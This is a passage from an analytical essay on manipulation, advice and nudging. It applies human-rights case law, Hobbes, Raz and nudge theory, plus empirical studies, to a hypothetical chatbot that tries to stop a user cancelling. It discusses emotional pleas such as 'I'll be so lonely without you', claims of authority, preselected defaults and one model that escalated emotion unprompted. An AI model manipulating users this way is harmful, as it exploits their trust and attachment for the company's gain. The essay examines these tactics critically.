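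The Court ruled in the officers' favour on their preaching to civilians, by seven votes to two. One officer had calmed a man who was raging at his wife and claiming to see Satan in her, and had then preached to the family and some neighbours. There was no evidence that they had felt obliged to listen.

Anastassia Zounara's situation was more like that of someone who turns to a companion chatbot in a crisis. Her marriage was breaking down after her husband joined the Pentecostal Church, and she went to the officers because she wanted to understand him. For about five months they urged her to join as well and told her that she and her children were possessed by the devil. She stated that she eventually developed psychological problems and broke off all contact.

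The Court accepted that Zounara had been in distress. But it did not find it established that she needed special protection or that the officers had put improper pressure on her, noting that she had been able to leave. Her leaving is weak evidence that there was no improper pressure, since someone can resist pressure for months, suffer harm from it and finally get away. The Court found that the officers had pressured Kokkalis, even though there is no sign that he ever converted. Valticos, again in the minority, thought that attempts at brainwashing could come "by flooding or drop by drop" and that an officer's uniform might impress civilians too.

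### The "mind control" charge in Moscow

In 2004 a Moscow district court dissolved the city's community of Jehovah's Witnesses, which had about 10,000 members, and permanently banned its activities. The court's accusations against the community included controlling its members' minds, breaking up families and encouraging people to refuse blood transfusions. In *Jehovah's Witnesses of Moscow and Others v. Russia* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found that none of the accusations justified the ban.

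The Court described the Russian courts' findings of mind control and psychological pressure as conjecture. The judges noted that "mind control" has no generally accepted scientific definition and that the Russian courts had not supplied one. Those courts had also failed to name anyone whose freedom of conscience the community had violated by such means. The prosecution's experts did not appear to have interviewed anyone the community had coerced into joining. When the community collected more than 10,000 signatures protesting against the case, the district court treated them as further proof of psychological pressure.

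The claim about families rested on the testimony of seven relatives, five of whom belonged to an organisation that had campaigned against the community. The Court said coercion means using force or intimidation to make someone act against her will, and it found no example of that. It suggested testing the claim statistically, by checking whether the families of Jehovah's Witnesses broke up significantly more often than those of Orthodox Christians or non-religious people. The judges thought a clear difference would prove causation. It would not be enough, since people in unhappy marriages may be more likely to join a new religious community. Still, the Court was willing to consider evidence about groups as well as individual testimony.

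On blood transfusions, the Court respected competent adults' refusals, even if others found them irrational or unwise, as it later did in *Pindo Mulla*. But it agreed that judges may ask whether a refusal is really the patient's own. It cited the 1992 English case *In re T*, in which a woman had refused blood under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. Lord Donaldson had said there that others may argue as strongly as they like, as long as the patient makes the final decision independently. He added that a patient's will is easier to override in some relationships, such as those with a spouse, a parent or a religious adviser. The Court found no sign of such influence in Moscow. Many members had filled in cards refusing blood long before any emergency, and there was no evidence that they had wavered in hospital.

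### Applying the criteria to a chatbot

In these cases the Court repeatedly considered the means of persuasion, the relationship between the two people, the listener's vulnerability, and the evidence of actual pressure, though it has never drawn up a checklist. The same factors could be applied to the reply Mara might get when she wants to cancel: "I'll be so lonely without you."

The reply contains no threat. It may be untrue, and the Greek statute listed fraud among the forbidden means, but the doorstep case suggests that a misleading opening is not enough to make persuasion improper. The treatment of inducements is harder to apply to business. Greek courts once convicted someone of proselytism for offering a scholarship, and the Court also counts material advantages as improper. A scholarship gives a person no reason to think a faith is true, but a lower price is a good reason for Mara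 to keep a subscription. Businesses therefore normally offer material advantages, even though doing so is one of the clearest examples of improper religious persuasion.

Rank mattered in *Larissis* because it made it hard for Antoniadis to withdraw from a conversation with an officer. A chatbot has no rank and cannot punish Mara, who can close the app mid-sentence, but emotional attachment can also make withdrawing hard. Lord Donaldson's remark suggests that a court might compare a chatbot companion of several years to a spouse or an adviser. That comparison would be harder to justify for an app that Mara uses mainly for sleep exercises. A company could not rely much on its chatbot's lack of intentions, since the Court found pressure that the officers may have applied unintentionally.

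The breakdown of Zounara's marriage did not make her vulnerable enough to be entitled to special protection, so Mara's stress and poor sleep will not entitle her to it either. But a company may know much more about its customer than a missionary knows about a stranger. If the system picks the lonely message because of its notes on Mara's guilt, that comes closer to taking advantage of her than anything the Greek courts established against Kokkinakis. According to Martens, the courts' only evidence that Kokkinakis had exploited Kyriakaki's naïvety was her statement that she had not fully understood him.

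The evidence in a chatbot case would also be very different. Martens complained that the Greek courts had only a vague idea of what Kokkinakis had said, whereas a chatbot company can store every word. But no third party is listening, as the cantor was in Kokkinakis's case. A company may hold millions of these conversations in private, and few users will complain about a sentence they found touching.

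The company could also run an experiment, showing the lonely message to a random half of the users who want to cancel and a plain confirmation to the rest, then counting how many in each group leave. This would be much better evidence of causation than a comparison of family break-ups. It would not identify which users stayed because of the message, or show by itself that they felt pressured. In *Jehovah's Witnesses of Moscow* the judges wanted the affected people named, but they were reviewing a permanent ban on a whole community. A rule against one kind of message is far milder, and a state could probably justify it with less evidence.

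The biggest difference concerns the persuader's own rights. The Court protects missionaries because spreading a faith is part of practising it. A company trying to keep a subscriber has only the weaker protection for commercial messages. Martens's argument about neutrality also loses its force here, since no state has to be neutral between honest and dishonest selling. These are good reasons to let states restrict a chatbot's emotional appeals more readily than a missionary's. But the listener usually has less at stake too, because paying for another month matters much less than changing one's religion.

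The Greek authorities prosecuted individual speakers for individual conversations. When a company sends the same sentence to a million people, each of them may lose very little, so it makes more sense to regulate the product's design than to judge each conversation separately.

### Freedom of thought as an absolute right

Article 9 allows states to restrict only the ways in which people manifest a religion or belief. On the usual reading, it gives absolute protection to their inner thoughts and beliefs (the *forum internum*), so no public interest can justify interfering with them. If manipulation by a chatbot counted as such an interference, a government could not excuse it by citing economic benefits or good intentions. The government would also have a duty to protect people from companies that manipulated them in this way.

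The barrister Alegre argued for roughly this position in *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* (2017). She divides the right into three parts: people may keep their thoughts to themselves, nobody may manipulate those thoughts, and nobody may penalise people for them. In her view, "thought" can include emotional states and trivial decisions such as which socks to wear. Any technology designed to manipulate how people think or feel would therefore arguably be unlawful, whatever its purpose. She applies this to political microtargeting and to a Facebook experiment that changed users' news feeds to alter their mood, and warns that even well-meant government nudges need careful design.

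Alegre acknowledges that nobody has settled where legitimate persuasion ends. But her argument depends on where that line is drawn, because she combines a very broad idea of thought with a right that allows no exceptions. Unless manipulation is defined narrowly, an advertisement for socks could violate human rights, and no justification would be accepted.

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel have proposed a separate right to mental self-determination. Alegre replies that lawyers should develop the existing right in Article 9 instead of designing a new one. Claimants can already invoke Article 9, whereas a new right would first need recognition. Either right would still need an account of which influences are acceptable. Bublitz and Merkel start from the presumption that influence through conscious and uncoerced processes, such as persuasion, is legitimate, but they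 allow exceptions.

Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, a report he wrote as the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, builds on this work. He observes that the Strasbourg Court has sidestepped the right, citing *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain*. In that case the authorities had helped to confine members of an alleged sect in a hotel for "deprogramming", and the Court decided it on the right to liberty. Shaheed proposes that anyone judging whether an influence is manipulative could consider:

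- whether the person gave free and informed consent to the practice;
- whether a reasonable person would notice the intended influence;
- whether the influencer exploits an imbalance of power;
- whether the influence causes or aims at harm, which some commentators regard as an aggravating factor and not a requirement.

Mara agreed to use a chatbot, but probably not to have it plead with her. A reasonable person would know that the company wants to keep her money, but might not realise that it designed the plea for that purpose. The company knows a great deal about her, but she is free to leave and the financial harm is 15 euros. The answer is therefore unclear. *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference with the Right to Freedom* (Keese and Leiser, 2025) proposes a test that also considers how significant the affected thought is, how often the influence occurs and how long it continues.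 On that test, as under Article 8, months of pleading would count for far more than a single message.

Cheong's *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (2024) defines manipulation much more broadly, as subtle and covert influence by an AI system without the user's full awareness. The influence need not be intentional, and its effect may be slight and gradual. She has good reason to define it this broadly, because people use chatbots to think aloud. A chatbot can therefore affect an idea before the user has fully formed it, and no single person at the company may have planned the effect. But Cheong also considers it unrealistic to eliminate AI manipulation, and recommends continuing human oversight through review boards and professional ethics rules. Such oversight is a sensible way to manage a risk, but it does not fit a right that forbids every interference.

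In her doctoral thesis *Reconceptualising the Place of the Forum Internum and Forum Externum*, based on Article 9 case law since the 1960s, Roberts (2019) disputes that the Court treats inner thought as a separate, absolutely protected sphere. She finds that the Court weighs how deeply a case touches someone's inner life against competing considerations. If she is right, proof that a chatbot had interfered with Mara's thinking would strengthen Mara's claim without deciding it. The air force case fits this reading because the judges looked at rank, persistence and the mildness of the penalties, and did not say that the airmen had an absolute right to be free from such influence.

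A strong right against manipulation can also give governments more power over what people hear. Shaheed reports warnings that states could use a duty to create good conditions for free thought as an excuse to control information or run re-education campaigns. The Conversation's *Freedom of thought is being threatened by states* suggests that the right will become globally relevant only if states or political factions find it useful for their own purposes. The Moscow authorities had already used freedom of conscience this way, citing it as one of their reasons for banning the Jehovah's Witnesses.

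## Recommendation, direction and emotional expression

An airman whose commanding officer asks about church may hear an order, as in the Greek case, and users can likewise take a chatbot's words as either advice or an instruction. In a recommendation, the speaker says that an option is good for the hearer, gives reasons and leaves the decision to her. In a direction, the speaker wants her to comply because of who is speaking, whatever she thinks of the reasons. Since a language model may not want anything, a chatbot's words have to be judged by how a reasonable user would understand them and what the company designed them to achieve.

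### Hobbes on counsel and command

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes drew nearly the same distinction in *Leviathan* (1651). He complained that people confuse commands with counsel because "do this" can be either, and that they can tell the two apart only by considering who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. Someone who commands offers no reason except his own will, while someone who counsels argues that the action will benefit the person he is advising. Hobbes thought counsel could not oblige anyone, because whoever ignores it bears the harm herself. If she promises in advance to follow it, he thought, it becomes a command.

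Hobbes's definition of counsel depends on what the speaker claims, not on what he privately intends. If the chatbot tells Mara, "I'd advise you to stay. You have done the sleep exercises on most nights since March", that is counsel, even though the company earns 15 euros a month if she agrees. But Hobbes's first condition for a good counsellor was that his interests should not conflict with those of the person he advises, and a company trying to keep a subscriber may well fail it. Mara can allow for that, as she would with a shop assistant, provided she remembers who runs the chatbot.

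Hobbes called a third kind of speech exhortation, or "counsel vehemently pressed". The speaker stops reasoning strictly about consequences and appeals to the listener's passions with metaphors and other tools of oratory. Hobbes inferred that such a speaker mainly wants some benefit for himself, but a friend who begs you to have a lump examined may want nothing for herself. He also thought exhortation was useful only with crowds, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the reasons. Mara, alone with her chatbot, can interrupt it whenever she likes, but when it says "I'll be so lonely without you", it gives her no reason about her own good to examine.

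That sentence fits none of Hobbes's categories well. It is closest to a plea, in which a speaker asks someone to act for the speaker's sake. If a lonely friend said it, Mara would have a reason to weigh against her budget. The same sentence from a chatbot may be worded as a plea without giving her that reason.

### Raz on authority

Hobbes explains what a command rests on, but says little about how following one affects a person's own thinking. Raz took this up in *The Morality of Freedom*. He argues that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's existing reasons rather than adding one more. If two people ask an arbitrator to settle their dispute, for example, each should act on her decision even if he would have weighed the arguments differently, because otherwise there was no point in asking her.

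Raz thought that deferring to someone else is normally justified if it helps a person follow the reasons that already apply to her better than she would by working things out herself. Most people, for example, are right to take the dose their pharmacist tells them to. But Raz also recognised that the value of running one's own life can count against deferring.

A chatbot that tells Mara "Don't cancel. I know what you need" claims this kind of authority. To justify it, the company would need evidence that people in Mara's position do better when they obey. The company has notes on her sleep and moods, but only Mara knows how much 15 euros matter this month and how much she misses her sister. She also has good reason to decide for herself how she spends her evenings, even if she sometimes decides badly.

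A listener can treat a recommendation as a direction even if the speaker does nothing to make it one. If Mara has decided to do whatever the chatbot suggests, she will stay when it says "I'd advise you to stay," without first thinking about her sleep.

### How emotional expression can turn advice into an instruction

When someone seems hurt, a considerate person wonders what she did and how to put it right. After reading "I'll be so lonely without you", Mara may stop asking whether the service is worth 15 euros and start asking whether she is willing to hurt someone. She may feel she owes it to the chatbot to stay. The message contains no instruction, but staying is the only obvious way to relieve the loneliness it expresses.

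Displayed concern works differently, by suggesting that the chatbot knows the user. People who worry about us have usually noticed something, so "I know what you need" can sound as if it comes from close attention. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feeling Machines*, a position paper from a spring school on emotional AI, that users may take soothing or nuanced replies as evidence of real empathy or insight. Saved notes strengthen this impression because the chatbot brings up things Mara told it. Unlike "I know what you need", the advice about her sleep includes the fact it relies on, so Mara can answer that she sleeps better because she changed jobs.

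It is easy to refuse a stranger. After a year of confiding in the chatbot every night, Mara may feel that refusing it is ungrateful, or that it ends a relationship. The lonely message makes this pressure explicit. Even the sensible advice about sleep is harder to turn down when it seems to come from a confidant.

A confident tone can hide how little the speaker knows. A language model can produce "I know what you need" as easily as "I'm not sure this is still helping you", and Mara cannot judge from the wording how much evidence supports either. The sleep advice has a milder version of this fault, because it doesn't mention that her sleep may have improved for reasons unrelated to the exercises.

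Someone who asks a chatbot about every quarrel and every purchase gets less practice at deciding, and may come to trust her own judgement less. A recommendation such as "I'd advise you to stay" can then have the same effect as a direction such as "Don't cancel."

A plain recommendation in place of the lonely message might read: "I'd suggest staying another month. You told me that talking in the evening helps you stop brooding, though I can't tell whether seeing your sister would help more. If you'd rather cancel, here is the link." This version leaves out the loneliness because it was never a reason to think staying would be good for Mara. Rewriting any emotional advice this way is a useful check, since it shows what reason remains without the feeling. "I know what you need" fails the check unless the company can say what she needs and how it knows.

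### An experiment on chatbot personality

These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence that they change decisions is mixed. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the EU and the UK chat for three minutes with a chatbot that asked them to support an invented wildlife charity. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to create eight versions of the chatbot, instructing each to be optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Each participant then decided how much of a virtual 10 euros to donate.

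Donations did not differ significantly between the eight versions of the chatbot. Neither an authoritative nor an emotional style had a detectable effect. Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than optimistic ones, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations.

The pessimistic chatbots also put participants in a worse mood and seemed less trustworthy and less competent to them. Genç and colleagues suggest that participants may have donated to relieve the bad mood, though they did not test this. If they are right, a sad message could lead Mara to keep paying so that she stops feeling bad, even if it doesn't make her trust the chatbot.

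The main experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a chatbot's authority, because many participants probably did not notice whether the chatbot was authoritative or submissive. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% could tell which it was meant to be, and fewer than a quarter recognised a submissive chatbot as submissive when it was also cheerful. Participants in the main experiment also had no history with the chatbot and were not donating their own money. Those who felt closer to the chatbot donated about one euro more for each step on a seven-step scale of closeness, but they rated their closeness after donating, so giving money may have made them feel closer.

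### How often people follow chatbot advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 2,302 people, run for the UK's AI Security Institute. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Among people with the most serious problems, 62% still said they had followed it. Giving the model personal details about the participant raised the first group's rate slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

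These are participants' own reports, and someone who was already planning to phone her brother would count as having followed advice to phone him. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, so the trial cannot show how many people would follow bad advice. At the follow-up, people who had discussed personal problems were on average no better off than those who had discussed hobbies. This gives little support to the view, in Raz's terms, that users do better by deferring.

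Experiments that record decisions directly find less influence. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their first choice, which 81% did. Nearly all of them moved towards the recommendation, but on average they made only about half of the suggested change. Across all participants, including those who changed nothing, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios.

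So most participants combined the advice with their own judgement, which is how people normally treat a recommendation. A directive in Raz's sense would have replaced their judgement. Less reassuringly, half of the participants also saw a short explanation of the recommended portfolio, and it made no detectable difference to how much weight they gave the advice, perhaps because they already had a table of returns and risks.

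In a third experiment, advice had no detectable effect. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a lottery prize of 97 pounds between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. The average donation was 25.8 pounds among those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, 28.3 pounds among those who discussed it with another participant and 30.4 pounds among those who discussed it with nobody. These differences were not statistically significant. Yet participants found the AI advisers much more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, so people can trust an adviser a great deal without changing their decision.

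The chatbot's recommendations may explain the result. When asked directly to make the decision, the model gave all 97 pounds to charity in each of 20 attempts. In conversation, it adjusted to the person it was talking to, and the amounts it suggested averaged about 37 pounds, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. Participants who thought their adviser, human or chatbot, agreed with them also tended to rate it as less manipulative. A chatbot that kept pushing for one answer might have had more effect, and a company that sells subscriptions has a financial interest in which answer users choose.

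### When users hand over the decision

Researchers arranged for people to receive advice in these experiments, whereas in ordinary use people seek it out, and some ask to be told what to do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns.

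The raters looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead a user to believe something false, to adopt value judgements that are not her own, or to act against her values. Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they occurred at these rates:

- distorted beliefs: about 1 in 1,300 conversations;
- distorted value judgements: about 1 in 2,100;
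- distorted actions: about 1 in 6,000.

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

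Some users treated Claude as an authority in Raz's sense, with little sign that they had asked whether it deserved to be one. They called it "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions or told it that it knew better than they did. Others asked for complete messages to partners and relatives and apparently sent them unchanged. A few came back with regrets, saying the message had not sounded like them. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, users more often showed signs of having been affected when they were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This correlation fits the idea that intimacy makes advice harder to refuse, but does not prove it.

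Among conversations that users rated with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her values or adopted a judgement that was not her own. That drop is less informative than it seems, because the raters often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret. Users who had apparently come to believe something false continued to approve of the conversations.

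Anthropic concludes that users are not passively manipulated, and that they give up their judgement voluntarily while Claude goes along with it. The data show that users usually ask for the verdicts and scripts they get. But the data cannot rule out that Claude's manner also influenced them, because nobody varied how warm or confident it was and compared the results.

The method has other limits. The raters saw each conversation on its own, so they could not know a user's real values or, in most cases, what she did next. Their ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The study also covers only one company's users and does not compare them with people who took the same problems to a friend. The rates are best read as estimates of how often conversations look risky.

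Studying conversations in isolation is a particularly poor way to find out whether consulting a chatbot repeatedly weakens people's judgement. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions with some participants, had a survey-based profile of others, and had no personal information about the rest. Repeated exposure affected how close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. Five days is too short to show whether anyone's judgement suffered. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications, so users do not stop checking reasons just because the advice comes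 from a chatbot.

In the pilot for that study, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation even though the researchers had not asked it to, and they rewrote its instructions to prevent this. A company could presumably also get this escalation without asking for it.

### The case for advice with feeling

Good human advisers show feeling too. When Mara's sister says "I'm worried about you", she tells Mara that she has noticed a change and thinks it is serious, faster than a list of reasons would. A chatbot's emotional language can communicate this too, if it matches how serious the situation is. "I'm worried about the chest pains you describe" conveys urgency whether or not the chatbot feels worry.

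A chatbot can convey urgency without claiming a feeling by saying, "Chest pain like this can be an emergency. Call an ambulance now." This direction is justified because someone who may be having a heart attack will do better by obeying than by deliberating. Sharma and colleagues likewise accept that a user's immediate safety should come before her empowerment when she is in an acute crisis. The distinction between recommending and directing therefore does not mean that chatbots must never direct.

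Cold advice may also fail to reach people, even when it is good. Chavan and colleagues point out that mechanical delivery or badly timed replies can make users uncomfortable and drive them away. In *When AI Gives Advice*, which reports two studies with 210 participants, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted advice on Reddit for both warmth and effectiveness. Advice can evidently be warm without losing quality, though the rankings do not show that warmth made it better.

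Some evidence points the other way. In the fundraising experiment, people found the rational chatbots more competent than the emotional ones, and in the pension experiment a bare table of numbers was enough to sway most participants. But choosing investments is very different from deciding whether to leave a husband, and someone in distress may need to feel understood before she can take in advice.

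A chatbot can make a recommendation warmly without pressuring the user. It could have answered Mara, "It sounds as though you miss your sister. If the exercises help, you can keep doing them without a subscription." This is at least as friendly as "I'll be so lonely without you", and she can follow or ignore the advice without feeling that she has let anyone down.

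## When a nudge respects the person nudged

If Mara gets the form with "Pause my subscription" already selected (reply C), the company has arranged her options so that one takes less effort, without advising her or telling her what to do. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this kind of influence famous in their book *Nudge* (2008). They argued that it could make people healthier and better off without forcing anyone, but many critics called it manipulation.

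### What counts as a nudge

Thaler and Sunstein use "choice architecture" to mean the way someone arranges and presents options. Their standard example is a school cafeteria that puts fruit where pupils reach it first. They define a nudge as any aspect of the choice architecture that changes people's behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives" (quoted in Hansen and Jespersen, 2013, *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*).

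Automatic renewal fits this definition. It is a default, so if Mara does nothing, she pays for another month. It predictably keeps people subscribed without forbidding anything. A preselected option on a cancellation form works slightly differently, because Mara has already decided to act and only has to overlook one detail for it to take effect. It is still a nudge if she can change the selection with one click.

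A reminder that the subscription renews on Friday is a nudge too, although it may lead one user to cancel and another to start using the app again. The definition requires only that the company can predict the overall effect, such as a rise in cancellations.

Warnings are harder to classify. "If you cancel, we will delete your saved notes" gives Mara a reason to hesitate. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) treats someone who changes her behaviour because of new information as deciding autonomously, so plain information is not a nudge in his sense. But he adds that information and nudging are often mixed. "You will lose ten months of memories" conveys the same fact while playing on people's dislike of losses. The deletion itself is a disadvantage the company has attached to leaving, and if Mara values her notes highly, it is more like a penalty than a nudge.

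The clause about incentives covers only economic ones, so taken literally, it would allow a 10,000-volt electric shock to count as a nudge. In a 2010 essay, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch also ruled out anything that makes an option noticeably more burdensome in "time, trouble, social sanctions, and so forth". Under their definition, a cancellation process with six screens and a compulsory phone call is not a nudge. Hansen and Jespersen adopt this amendment and add that a nudge must be an intentional attempt to influence someone.

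### Which of Mara's replies are nudges

Reply A, which gives the price and a cancellation link, nudges Mara only through details such as where the link appears. Reply B is a recommendation, though the company also frames her decision by mentioning her sleep and leaving out the 180 euros she has paid. Reply C, the preselected pause, is clearly a nudge.

"I'll be so lonely without you" (reply D) meets Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, since it removes no option and costs no money. It probably fails Hausman and Welch's definition, because hurting someone who has confided in you, or seems to have, is a social cost. Even "Don't cancel. I know what you need" (reply E) could pass as a nudge under Thaler and Sunstein's definition, because nothing happens to Mara if she ignores it.

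Calling something a nudge does not show that it is acceptable. Thaler signs copies of *Nudge* with the phrase "nudge for good", which suggests that not all nudges are good.

### Conditions for a legitimate nudge

Defenders of nudging usually begin by arguing that people can easily opt out. Anyone who wants cake can walk past the fruit, and Mara can click "Cancel". Hansen and Jespersen find this defence inconsistent, because Thaler and Sunstein justify nudging on the ground that people often fail to act on their considered preferences, and so cannot assume that people who dislike a nudge will manage to resist it. An easy exit is still necessary, but whether it is easy in practice is an empirical question. If many people who open the form to cancel end up with a pause and complain when the charges resume, the exit was not easy enough.

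Transparency is a second condition, and Bovens distinguishes two kinds. In the first, a government announces that it uses certain psychological techniques. In the second, people can recognise each instance when they meet it. He argues that an announcement is not enough, because a government could announce that it will hide subliminal images in television programmes and viewers still could not spot them. Since he thinks nudges "work best in the dark", he requires only that a watchful person could recognise the nudge and object to it, not that every nudge be labelled.

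Hansen and Jespersen use this idea to classify nudges by whether they make people reflect or work automatically, and by whether people could reasonably be expected to recognise their aim and method.

| | Recognisable | Not recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts reflection | "Look right" painted on London streets | A doctor's wording that makes one treatment sound safer |
| Works automatically | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Smaller plates in a cafeteria |

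They regard the nudges in the right-hand column as manipulative. The plate example comes from the food researcher Brian Wansink. Journals later retracted more than a dozen of his papers, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the category than as evidence of an effect.

The preselected pause works mostly automatically. It is recognisable in principle, because Mara can see the mark beside "Pause my subscription" and guess why the company put it there. But people don't always notice defaults. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reports two studies in which only about a third of participants noticed that an option had come preselected. Almost 60% noticed when a message pointed it out. In another study, 71% of students noticed a default without any help. Reply C therefore belongs in the left-hand column only for users who notice the preselection, and many would miss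 it, which puts it in the right-hand column for them.

A strict transparency rule would also forbid some useful nudges. Stripes painted on Lake Shore Drive in Chicago make drivers feel that they are speeding up before a dangerous curve, and most drivers will not work out how the stripes create that feeling. De Marco and Douglas point out in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can sometimes resist a nudge without noticing it. A pupil who has been looking forward to cake all morning can walk past the fruit without wondering why it is there.

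The third condition is that a nudge should serve the person's own goals, "as judged by themselves" in Thaler and Sunstein's phrase. Bovens is less worried about nudges that help people do what they already want but fail to do through ignorance, inertia, weak will or reluctance to think about something unpleasant. He worries more when a nudge benefits society at the person's expense, or when she has good reason to think she is an exception to the rule behind it. Mara has said she wants to save money and see more of her sister, so a nudge designed to help her overcome inertia would preselect "Cancel".

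The company might answer that she also wants to sleep better. Hausman argues in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that the standard assumes each person has a stable ranking of preferences, which behavioural economics has disproved. If Mara ranks sleep, money and her sister differently from one evening to the next, the company can pick whichever goal favours renewal and truthfully call it hers. The standard still rules out some nudges. A pause that ends in automatic charges after a month serves none of the goals she gave for cancelling, whereas one that lasts until she ends it would save her as much money as cancelling.

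Thaler and Sunstein also propose a publicity test, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. A government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its citizens, and they recommend the same rule for companies. The test is useful for judging system prompts. A company could defend preselecting a pause by saying that many people who cancel come back, but it would be embarrassed to publish an instruction such as "when users try to leave, say you will be lonely".

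Hansen and Jespersen object that a thoroughly paternalistic government could pass this test, and that being willing to defend a technique does not make it visible to the people it affects. Thaler and Sunstein themselves would reject subliminal advertising even if a government announced it in advance. The test has another weakness when applied to a chatbot company, because users may never see the system prompt they would have to judge, whereas voters can remove a government whose explanation they dislike.

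### Does nudging bypass reasoning?

A nudge could meet all these conditions and still influence Mara without giving her a reason. Hausman and Welch think this is a problem in itself. They describe autonomy as people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation, and argue that pushing people by means other than rational persuasion reduces it (quoted in Collins, 2018, *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*). They compare a driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it with someone who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message on television. The law leaves the driver fewer acceptable options but lets her choose among them, while the message reduces the man's control over his choice without removing any options. Gingerich (2015) quotes their conclusion that attempts to undermine this control are on the face of it as threatening to liberty "as is overt coercion".

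An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine replies that critics and defenders of nudging share a mistaken view of the mind, and that nudges need not threaten autonomy. This could be true if fast, automatic responses are often responses to reasons. For example, people may accept a preselected option because they take it as a recommendation from someone who knows the product. In that case, reply C is closer to advice than it looks, but it comes from a seller who profits if Mara follows it.

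The best-known defence of nudging is that people cannot avoid choice architecture, since a cafeteria, for example, has to put some food first. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, argues that people always exercise their agency within some choice architecture and that nudges leave this agency fully intact. Hansen and Jespersen answer that accidental influence does not excuse deliberate influence, just as the fact that everyone dies does not excuse killing. Hausman and Welch accept that shaping choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it, but they say that someone who does so on purpose still imposes her will on another person.

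A chatbot has to say something too, and no wording is perfectly neutral. Even if the company leaves "Pause" and "Cancel" both unselected, one has to come first. But this defence covers only the influence that the company cannot avoid. The company can leave both options unselected, and Mara then needs one click to choose. It also doesn't have to search her notes for the appeal that she will find hardest to refuse.

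Hausman and Welch also ask whether a nudge distorts a decision more than ordinary human weaknesses would without it. Without the lonely message, Mara might keep paying because she forgot to cancel. The message adds another distortion by making her worry about abandoning a program.

It may matter that nobody at the company wrote the plea. Under Hansen and Jespersen's definition, a plea the model produced by accident is not a nudge, because nobody intended it to influence the user. The company loses this excuse once it learns that such pleas keep people subscribed and decides to leave them in.

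### Hypernudges and boosts

The philosopher Daniel Susser has asked what would change if the cafeteria rearranged itself for every person who walked in. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* (Faraoni, 2023) explains that websites can already do this. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung called the technique a "hypernudge". A system collects data about a person, looks for patterns that predict her responses, adjusts what she sees, and uses her reaction to adjust again. Mara's chatbot might offer a discount, record that she ignored it, and bring up her sleep next time.

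This makes Bovens's condition much harder to meet. A watchful customer can see where the fruit is on the counter and ask a friend what they saw. Mara sees only her own conversation and cannot tell what the chatbot would have said to someone less prone to guilt. Schmidt describes a similar worry about governments, whose critics say nudges are less conspicuous than taxes or bans and therefore harder to bring under democratic control. An auditor with access to many conversations could compare what the chatbot says to different users.

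Faraoni goes further and claims that such systems identify what will sway each individual without guesswork. The British trial of personal advice does not support this much confidence, because giving the model personal details made people only slightly more likely to report following its advice.

A hypernudge could also do harm slowly. Fritzen (2023), in *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy*, argues that AI worsens two wrongs that nudging can involve, manipulation and infantilisation. Bovens had already raised the possibility of infantilisation, suggesting that people who are constantly steered towards good choices may, in the long term, become worse at making them. He admitted that this would be hard to test, and that the opposite could happen if people come to like what they were nudged to do.

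Some researchers prefer boosts, which build a person's own competence, to nudges. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff helped establish the distinction. A doctor gives patients a boost by teaching them to translate a percentage into a number of people so that they understand a medical risk, and nudges them by presenting the percentage that makes them choose the recommended treatment. A boost needs the person's cooperation, and she can keep using what she learns after it ends.

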